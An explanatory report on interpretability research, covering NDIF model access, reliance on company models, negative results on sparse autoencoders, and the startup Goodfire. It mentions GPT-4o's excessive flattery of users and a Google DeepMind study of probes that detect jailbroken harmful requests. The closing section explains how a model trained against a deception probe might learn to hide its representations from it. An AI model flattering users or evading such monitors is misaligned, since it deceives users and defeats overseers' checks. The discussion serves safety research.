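The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs large models for interpretability researchers. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. A researcher uses a free package called NNsight to write a few lines of code specifying which activations to read or change. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF, which carries them out while running a model it has already loaded. The researcher gets back only the values they asked to save.

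In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, code gives Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The same code works on the version with 405 billion parameters, which needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold its weights. Because many researchers share one running copy, none of them has to rent the machines.

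According to NDIF's *Get Started*, researchers can use any model NDIF hosts after registering for a free key. They do not have to send a company a proposal or their results. However, they still depend on companies for most of the models. Those displayed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released for download. NDIF cannot offer Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT because it does not have their weights.

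The Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* explains that NNsight lets people probe a large model without holding its weights. A company could in principle use NNsight as a protected interface to a closed model.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* names the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) among its supporters. NAIRR is a US program that began as a pilot in 2024. Researchers submit proposals, and those selected receive computing time, data or access to models, though computing time alone does not give them access to the internals of a closed model. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed resources to the pilot, so its resources are not wholly public.

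Google and Meta release finished models without most of the text used to train them. Ai2, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, released its Olmo 3 models with training data, training recipes and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can download all of this without asking permission, and can study how a model came to have a feature as well as whether it has one. They cannot learn from Olmo whether a much larger commercial model works the same way.

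### Which models researchers study

Several groups have measured how heavily researchers rely on company models. A 2023 survey by Aitken and colleagues recorded the models and datasets used in each of 100 papers, along with the earlier results each paper tried to beat, and noted whether anyone from industry had helped produce them. They expected industry's share of these citations to match its share of all papers in the field's main archive, which was 13.3 percent in 2022. For citations to work published that year, industry's share was more than half in every category.

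That baseline is too low because it assumes that researchers cite all papers about equally often. Researchers cite the most useful models and the best results more often, and companies can afford to produce more of those. The comparison shows that language research relies on industry, which few people dispute, but it makes this reliance look more surprising than it is.

In November 2026, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues published a much larger count, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They used a language model to extract the name of every model used in 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of the papers from 2023 onward, 48 percent used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 54 percent used an open-weight one. Many used both. Meta's models appeared in two-thirds of the papers that used open weights, followed by those of Alibaba,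 Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. Where the researchers could determine a model's size, 44 percent of mentions were of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The papers cover the whole field of language technology, and many used a model only as a tool, for example to label data.

In the best count for interpretability itself, which is older, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and looked up the largest open-weight model in each. They rated the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25 percent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent, although much better open models were available. The shortage of good open models therefore explains only part of the gap. The researchers suspect that the cost and difficulty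 of running large models explain much of the rest, and they built NDIF to reduce both.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a newer but rougher source, used language models to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025. The Llama, GPT and Mistral families received the most attention. Most findings came from measuring and comparing models without changing anything inside them. The minority that involved such changes relied mainly on open models. The software examined only the papers that looked most relevant, about 15 percent of the total, so these proportions may not hold for the conference as a whole.

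Benchmarks can reinforce the habit of studying the same few models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods, uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, all of which come from companies. It uses them partly because they are prominent in the field, and anyone who wants to compare a new method with the published scores now has a reason to use them too.

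### Whether supply steers the questions

These counts show that interpretability researchers work mostly on a few released models, many of them small, and that the leading commercial models are mostly closed to them. Those limits affect which questions researchers ask. Citing a 2023 report by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, haleymoller concludes that researchers with limited access abandon questions that require seeing a model's internals and settle for studying its outward behavior.

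The claim that suppliers' preferences shape researchers' choice of topics is an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker. Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small and so many others have studied it. They would favor convenient models even if suppliers had no preferences about their research. OpenAI selects proposals for its credit program by their fit with its priorities, but the grants are small and cannot buy access to activations, so they can hardly have changed the direction of interpretability research.

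Gemma Scope is a more plausible influence because it is a very large subsidy for one method. Yue's account of how company resources affect dual-affiliated researchers' choice of projects also applies here. A student choosing between studying SAEs that Google has already trained and developing a rival method that needs $200,000 of computing will probably study the SAEs, even if Google has no preference.

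Nobody seems to have measured this effect. One could compare how often researchers used SAEs on Gemma 2 and on similar models that had no free set of SAEs, before and after August 2024. The result would need careful interpretation, because researchers were already excited about SAEs and Google was partly responding to that. OpenAI's lottery for ChatGPT places could provide a cleaner test of company support in general. The winners and losers should differ only by chance, so a later difference in their topics or in what they say about OpenAI would be good evidence of influence. This test would give a numerical estimate of that influence, though it would not cover studies of model internals.

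Freely available weights make universities more independent when they publish criticism, because no company can take back a downloaded model. Other researchers can still check a skeptical finding about Gemma, for example, whether or not Google likes it. Companies can withdraw closed models. Dong and colleagues found that, of the papers that used a closed model from the three big providers, 72 percent relied on at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement, and 34 percent on one that it had already shut down. Governments can also interrupt access, as the United States did in 2026 with Anthropic's Fable model.

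Open-weight models give researchers only limited independence from companies. Michaelov and colleagues note that running an open-weight model can take substantial computing resources and expertise, whereas companies design closed models to be easy to use. A company that releases one model also has no duty to release the next. If Meta or Google stopped releasing models, findings about the old ones would gradually become less informative about the systems people use.

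Open models also help companies. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, the interpretability startup, had used Olmo 3 to study preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and teach it to favor the better one. This training made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data meant to fix the problem while keeping the other improvements.

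The company also developed a way to predict such changes before a full training run. The method identified one that nobody would have thought to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Leon Bergen, one of the work's main authors, is a researcher at Goodfire and an associate professor at the University of California, San Diego. He said that because Ai2 had made every stage reproducible, the team did not have to guess which part of the training had caused an effect. The project is a good advertisement for Olmo, so Ai2 has its own reason to publicize it. Goodfire got research material that Google and Meta do not release with their models. University researchers with no tie to Goodfire can use the same data and checkpoints to test its conclusions.

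## Sparse autoencoders: who published the negative results

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is one test of whether interpretability researchers publish skeptical findings. AI companies did much to develop the method. Since January 2025, several groups, including one at Google DeepMind, have reported that SAEs often do no better than simpler methods.

### An earlier case: saliency maps

Google researchers had helped to discredit popular interpretability methods before. In the 2010s many people explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. They mostly judged these maps by eye. If a model recognized a bird and the map highlighted the bird, the map looked right.

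In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erases what the model learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a model. The researchers then trained models on shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests.

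"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" came from researchers at Google Brain and Berkeley. Google had invented one of the methods that did poorly, Integrated Gradients, but neither of the two that failed outright. People could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomized much of the model, although the signs of the underlying numbers had changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that the outcome depends on the task. Its test images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. The original result is therefore weaker evidence against Guided Backpropagation than it first seemed.

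### How sparse autoencoders became popular

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the idea that a language model stores more concepts than it has numbers at each layer, so each number helps represent many concepts. SAEs are meant to separate these concepts. In the fall of 2023, two papers, one of them from Anthropic, applied SAEs to small language models and found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terms. During 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI on GPT-4 and Google on Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

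*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight versions of the sparse autoencoder that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024. Five came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites researchers who hoped to list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model would never lie.

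Nobody has a true list of the concepts in a language model, so developers compared SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. Few people tested whether SAEs were better than other methods at useful tasks. In early 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that they were not. In one, SAE features separated facts about geography less well than the model's own neurons did. In the other, suppressing SAE features worked less well than simpler methods for making a model forget about bioweapons.

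### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on two tasks. Detection means deciding whether a passage involves a given concept. Steering means changing the model's activations so that its answers include the concept. Seven of the eight authors worked at Stanford and the eighth at Pr(AI)²R, a small research group.

AxBench took its concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of Google's free SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept, it used 72 answers that involved the concept, written by an OpenAI model, and 72 ordinary answers. An SAE detects a concept with the one feature that carries its label, while the competing methods learn from the 144 examples. These methods include the difference in means, which Marks and Tegmark used to find a direction for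 truth.

The detection score, called AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (a), followed the user's instruction (b) and read fluently (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. This prevents a method from doing well by making the model produce incoherent text about bridges.

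| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, the authors' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

SAEs were much worse than linear probes at detection when the researchers chose features by label. They nearly caught up when the researchers used the examples to choose a better feature, but still did only about as well as a program that counts words. In steering, telling the model what to write about worked best by a wide margin, and the linear probe did even worse than the SAE.

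Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' low scores to poor automatic labels, which often describe particular words rather than ideas. They also had an interest of their own that a list of company ties would not show, since their paper introduces ReFT-r1 as a better alternative. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, paid for part of the work. In the acknowledgments, Wu and colleagues thank Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which had invested in SAEs, for suggestions on choosing SAE features.

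Sixteen months later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They used labeled data to choose and label the features, and the SAEs then steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in the original comparison. The SAEs' low scores on AxBench therefore seem to reflect bad labels as well as bad features. But LoRA scored well below prompting, and SAEs lose one of their main advantages over probes if they need labeled data.

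### Probing at MIT and Google DeepMind

Kantamneni and colleagues chose a task they thought SAEs might do well on. They gathered 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, trained five ordinary types of classifier on its activations, and compared them with classifiers that used 16 or 128 features from Google's SAEs.

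Someone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the alternatives on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked the method for each dataset that did best on a separate set of examples, once with SAEs among the options and once without. They then compared the two choices on the test data. Adding SAEs made results slightly worse on average. It also did not meaningfully improve them when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, SAEs did not help when many of the training labels were wrong.

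They also often performed worse on unfamiliar text. One feature detected English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French.

Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their SAE classifiers do the same, SAEs won on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when they added an ordinary probe that could also use every token. A team that stopped before this last comparison could easily have published a false success in good faith. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check whether the same problem explained Anthropic's result because they did not have its dataset.

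In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead authors say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong alternative. They write that this discouraged them because "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" lists MIT as the affiliation of three of its five authors and gives none for the other two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. Both worked at Google DeepMind and had helped make the SAEs that the paper tested. A reader relying on the listed affiliations would think the paper was purely academic. Two of the MIT authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, did the work in MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and Nanda was the senior author.

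Rajamanoharan and Nanda also contributed to a March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team wanted to detect harmful requests to a model, including those disguised with jailbreaks. It trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts that included some jailbreaks and tested them on 3,850 prompts that included different ones. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the new jailbreaks because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

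The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they were clearly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on SAE reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the SAEs were discarding some of the relevant information.

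SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. They did not rule out returning to this research and still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behavior. The team mentioned this change of direction when it released *Gemma Scope 2*.

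### Random models and unstable features

Three other groups asked whether SAEs find something real in a model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol adapted a test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, then scored the features automatically. For each feature, a language model read texts that activated it, described what they had in common, and used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Features from random models often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

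The Bristol group first posted the work in January 2025 under a title to the effect that SAEs can interpret random models. The ICLR 2026 version has a title that describes the result better, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Some patterns in text remain after it passes through a random model, so an SAE may find describable features in that model's activations. The features of trained models were more abstract, especially in later layers, but the usual scores did not capture the difference.

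Paulo and Belrose, at the nonprofit EleutherAI, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the two as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42 percent of features met this threshold. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger SAE, 30 percent did.

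Many of the unmatched features were still easy to describe, so each SAE probably misses some meaningful features that another would find. An older type of SAE gave more stable results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

Paulo and Belrose also learned privately from Google DeepMind that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random numbers. Another group had reported that features in neighboring layers of Gemma 2 matched well, and they think this result probably depended on Google's choice. Such a detail can mislead researchers who use a company's free tools, even if the company has no wish to influence them.

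In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Each explained about 71 percent of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

The team then trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for editing a model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. In the least restrictive version, a feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, so some learning was still possible. The result is stronger evidence against the standard scores than against SAEs.

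Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, or about $24 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A lack of computing power therefore cannot explain why such checks came so late.

### What defenders of the method say

Marks, the first author of the truth-probe study, had moved to Anthropic by the time the Google DeepMind post came out. Marks argued in a reply that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. Finding the right concepts doesn't guarantee that a classifier using only a few of them will cope better with new data. Marks thought the experiments were valuable, but as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general more than about SAEs.

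A member of the Google DeepMind team answered that the probing result was only one reason for the change of plan. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, had several known defects, and had successes that seemed narrow. The team member argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for them should not have been so hard. Marks then conceded that anyone who had expected a complete and accurate list of a model's features should be disappointed.

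Marks wrote that when a method that requires no understanding of the model beats SAEs at a task, people should usually become less confident in interpretability as a whole. This argument was not especially convenient for Anthropic, although the company's heavy investment in SAEs might lead a reader to suspect Marks of defending its work.

Other defenders distinguish finding known concepts from discovering unknown ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". AxBench and the probing studies mostly tested known concepts. A researcher can collect examples of these and train a probe, which isn't possible for a problem nobody has thought of.

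This defense is reasonable, but it needs examples in which SAEs discover something that simpler methods miss, and some promising cases have become less impressive. Marks and others used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies, without needing examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, then found that an ordinary classifier could do the same. They still considered the SAE easier to use because public tools for browsing its features already existed.

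By late 2026, many researchers regarded SAEs as one exploratory tool among several, and the old doubts about them persisted. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) adds that an SAE's "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility". A claim from the same month that people can read individual neurons without SAEs raised the question of whether anyone needs them.

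### Who published, and where

The table shows who produced the main skeptical findings. The last column gives the number of months from October 2023, when Anthropic published its first SAE paper, to each finding's first appearance.

| Finding | Employers and outside support | Where it appeared | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs trained on the same data share less than half of their features (Paulo and Belrose) | EleutherAI | Preprint, January 2025 | 15 |
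| Random and trained models get similar scores (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) | University of Bristol | Preprint, January 2025; ICLR 2026 | 15 |
| Simpler methods detect and steer better (Wu and colleagues) | Stanford, Pr(AI)²R; Open Philanthropy grants | Preprint, January 2025; ICML 2025 | 15 |
| SAEs do not improve probing (Kantamneni and colleagues) | MIT, Google DeepMind; MATS, a US National Science Foundation fellowship | Preprint, February 2025; ICML 2025 | 16 |
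| Linear probes detect harmful requests better (Smith and colleagues) | Google DeepMind | Blog post, March 2025 | 17 |
| Partly random SAEs score almost as well (Korznikov and colleagues) | HSE University, AXXX and other institutes | Preprint, February 2026; ICML 2026 | 28 |

Google DeepMind employees worked on two of the six papers. Their team had given away hundreds of SAEs, so its willingness to publish negative results about them is evidence against the idea that AI companies simply suppress bad news about interpretability. Anthropic had also published an unflattering result, as Wu and colleagues note. Its 2024 study of steering with SAE features found that stronger steering damaged a model's other abilities. On probing, the company researchers and the academics reached much the same conclusions.

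Google's free tools also made criticism easier. Three of the six studies used Gemma Scope, and all three appeared within eight months of its release. It is hard to say whether the criticism would have come much later without these tools, because the groups in Bristol and at EleutherAI trained their own SAEs.

The table includes only published results. Suppose ten teams find SAEs useful for some task and ten find them useless. If nine of the successful teams publish but only three of the others do, readers see three successes for every failure, although the true ratio is one to one. Nobody knows the real numbers for SAEs. Few negative results appeared before 2025, perhaps because researchers withheld them or because few had run the tests. The publication dates also don't show how long each team waited after getting its result.

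### Approval inside companies

Employers may have stopped some results from being published. In April 2025, about a week after the SAE post, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. Seven current and former scientists described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and said they had to persuade more people before publishing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Google DeepMind said its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

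The SAE post was unlikely to cause much trouble under such rules. Google does not sell SAEs, and the experiments used Gemma 2, an open-weight model that was nine months old. The post also contained good news for the company, because linear probes can monitor a model for harmful requests using little compute. Its publication shows that Google DeepMind researchers can criticize a research method they helped develop. A report that a safeguard on Gemini does not work would be a much better test of how freely they can publish.

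The form of publication may matter too. Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider their material a good fit for a paper, and they posted it on a forum, where a moderator promoted it partly because it reported negative results. Readers could so learn about the failure quickly, and critics replied within days. But a blog post does not go through peer review, and people who search only conference proceedings will miss it.

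### Careers and the taste for new methods

Attachment to a method can also make researchers less willing to report skeptical findings, with or without a company tie. Rajamanoharan is an encouraging counterexample, having led the design of two of the eight SAE versions before co-leading the post against them. But the whole team was moving to other subjects, and its members still had jobs. A doctoral student with a half-finished thesis on SAEs would have more to lose from the same conclusion.

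Conferences may also favor new methods over tests of old ones. For their ICML position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, published in 2023 and 2024 at the three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77 percent as proposing a new method, 17 percent as proposing a new way to evaluate methods, and 11 percent as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. About 11 percent tested explanations on people. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent.

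These figures cover only accepted papers, so they don't show how often researchers submit skeptical work or how often reviewers reject it. The skeptical SAE papers at ICML show that reviewers will accept such work, but a paper may have a better chance if it also offers something new than if it only reports that a popular method failed. Wu and colleagues also presented a benchmark and a new method, and Korznikov and colleagues offered their random comparisons as a standard check for future SAEs.

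Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Sixteen had chosen a method partly because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Eight had either assumed that their explanations matched the model's behavior or not checked. Yet 26 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer. Still, a method can evidently become and remain popular without much testing.

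The position paper recommends that researchers state what an explanation is for, define the properties it needs, test whether it has them, and show that someone can act on it. It does not call for a pause in developing methods, and it mostly exempts work that studies a model's internals purely to understand how deep learning works. SAE researchers with that aim could therefore say that much of the criticism does not apply to them, though it applies more strongly when they promise better safety or control.

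Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning had clear signs of progress, such as rising scores on shared benchmarks, but that explanation research has no comparable measure. They are replying to the objection that good foundations might emerge from trying many methods, since practice often comes before theory in machine learning. The SAE results support their reply. Newer versions improved reconstruction, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

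In the blog post *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) traces the paper to a 2023 workshop on practical uses of explanations. The organizers received surprisingly few papers about real applications and wondered whether companies were using the methods successfully out of public view. That question was one reason for the survey, which found some optimism but no reliable way for users to measure the benefits.

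Employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, eBay and Bosch helped write the paper, one of the broadest recent criticisms of the field, with researchers from Harvard, Duke and Rutgers. The habits it criticizes are also common among academics, who have their own reasons to prefer proposing a new method to carefully testing an old one.

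## Goodfire: a company that sells interpretability and works with academics

Goodfire, a startup in San Francisco, sells interpretability. Unlike Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have no business if it stopped doing interpretability research. It also hires academics, writes papers with them and has helped organize a meeting about the field's future.

### Funding and products

Goodfire's first leaders were Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, who came from a recruiting startup, and Tom McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The company is a public benefit corporation, a business legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Deng (2024) wrote in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* that the product would let developers see what happens inside a model and correct it with less retraining. Goodfire reported two much larger investment rounds in *Announcing Our $50M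 Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons |
| 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

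In the 2025 announcement, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Anthropic now gains from the field's success both because it cites interpretability as a safety measure for its own models and because it owns part of Goodfire, which sells it.

Goodfire's product in 2025 was Ember, a platform meant to give users direct access to any model's internal features so that they could change its behavior. By February 2026 the company described a broader "model design environment" for studying, altering and monitoring models, which its staff use for their own research and with selected customers. Partners have included Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which used Goodfire's tools on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire also studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers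 for Alzheimer's disease.

Customers pay Goodfire for a working result, so it has little reason to defend any single method. In 2025 it listed SAEs among its researchers' achievements. Later its staff discussed on Latent Space, a technology podcast, why SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent or personal information. Goodfire can easily admit that SAEs disappoint, but it would find it much harder to admit that nobody can understand models well enough to edit them reliably. Its research is therefore more likely to be biased on that question than on the merits of SAEs.

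### Ties to universities

Some of Goodfire's staff paused academic careers to join. In October 2025, the company announced a fellowship program for interpretability research. McGrath co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with colleagues from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Leon Bergen, a main author of the work on Olmo, has a dual affiliation. David Bau of Northeastern and Christopher Potts of Stanford commented on a draft of McGrath's 2026 essay about training.

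Ties can also begin after someone has spoken as an outsider. The 2024 funding announcement described Nick Cammarata as a leading interpretability researcher formerly at OpenAI, and quoted him calling Goodfire's team the best one to bring the research into practical use. By 2026 he worked at Goodfire. He may have had no connection with the company when he praised it, and a disclosure rule could not reasonably have required him to report a future job.

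### The August 2025 meeting

Goodfire and Anthropic organized a meeting of academic and company researchers in August 2025 called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". They invited participants to contribute short discussion papers. Potts (2025) publicly posted a draft of *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* before the meeting to start a wider discussion.

In the paper, Potts replies to six kinds of skepticism. Some people think nobody will ever understand neural networks. Potts answers that engineers built these systems and that they are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Others think AI needs engineering results more than theories, and Potts answers that an epidemiologist would not do without genetics. A third group regards interpretability as only analysis, by definition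 separate from any improvement that follows. Potts thinks this defines the field too narrowly.

Others say that interpretability has not improved AI models. Potts points to a 2013 study in which researchers used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a better one, and to later discoveries about language models that led to new designs. Some of these examples count as interpretability only because Potts includes informal, ad hoc study of how networks behave, which almost any careful engineer does. This broad definition also helps Potts answer the fifth objection, that simple methods with more computing power always beat clever ones based on human insight. Potts replies that researchers studied what models had learned and found better ways to represent each word's position in a text, which helped models handle much longer texts.

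Potts largely agrees with the skeptics about safety, and could not point to a safety success from interpretability. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users excessively. People noticed this from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI diagnosed and fixed it without studying the model's internal mechanisms. If a livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment. The paper ends by recommending deeper theory, work on phenomena people care about, more concrete improvements to models and less dependence on AI safety as the field's purpose.

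The conveners had reason to welcome some of this advice. Goodfire's business is improving models, and six months later it announced a large research program on doing so. But Potts had independent reasons for the recommendation. The verdict on safety was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had published an essay four months earlier presenting interpretability as a way to catch dangerous models.

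A company that convenes such a meeting influences the field mainly by choosing whom to invite. Invitations can work like the selective funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, though more weakly. Potts criticizes the field's safety record but also calls interpretability one of his favorite research areas "of all time". Someone who considers the whole field a poor use of money is less likely to be invited to plan its next five years, or to accept. Companies' role also has an innocent explanation, since much of the expertise is in companies and someone has to organize the meeting.

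Posting the paper reduced the problem because researchers who had not been invited could read and dispute its argument, and later readers can compare it with what the organizers did afterward. If every participant also posted their papers, and the organizers published the guest list and who paid for travel, outsiders could judge the meeting's influence.

### Using interpretability to train models

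Goodfire published McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* on the day it announced its $150 million funding round. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to use interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts of that it keeps. Goodfire calls this "intentional design".

The essay illustrates it with a text that solves simple arithmetic problems in the speech of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used an SAE to estimate how strongly training on the text would affect each feature. For one feature the estimate is

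s = average over tokens of z × (d · g),

where z is the feature's activation at that token, d is the feature's direction in the space of activations, and g is the gradient, which records how small changes in the activations would change the model's error. Besides arithmetic and pirate speech, the features that training would strengthen included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

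A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate behavior. According to McGrath, deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way, but other algorithms can separate the two. Eventually, a language model might inspect every training example this way and use written principles to decide what the model being trained should learn from it.

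Goodfire's main practical result at the time concerned hallucinations. It trained a probe to detect them and used the probe's output as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. Goodfire ran the probe on the activations of a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. It reports that this halved hallucinations and that, to its researchers' surprise, the probe could still detect them in the trained model.

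Many people who work on AI safety consider this kind of training dangerous, and some call it "the most forbidden technique". They want to use interpretability to check finished models, and they fear that a model trained against a detector will learn to evade it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them invented, and a probe catches 180 of those. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe catches only 20. The model may have almost stopped inventing answers, or it may invent as many as before but represent them in a way the probe misses. Researchers can find out which by checking the answers against the facts, but they have no such check for whether a model intends to deceive its users, which is where people would most like to trust a probe.

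McGrath acknowledges the tension and suggests using different tools for the two purposes. Faster tools such as SAEs would guide training, and slower, more thorough ones would test the result. McGrath also concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. The essay describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and as needing extensive testing before anyone uses them on a leading model.

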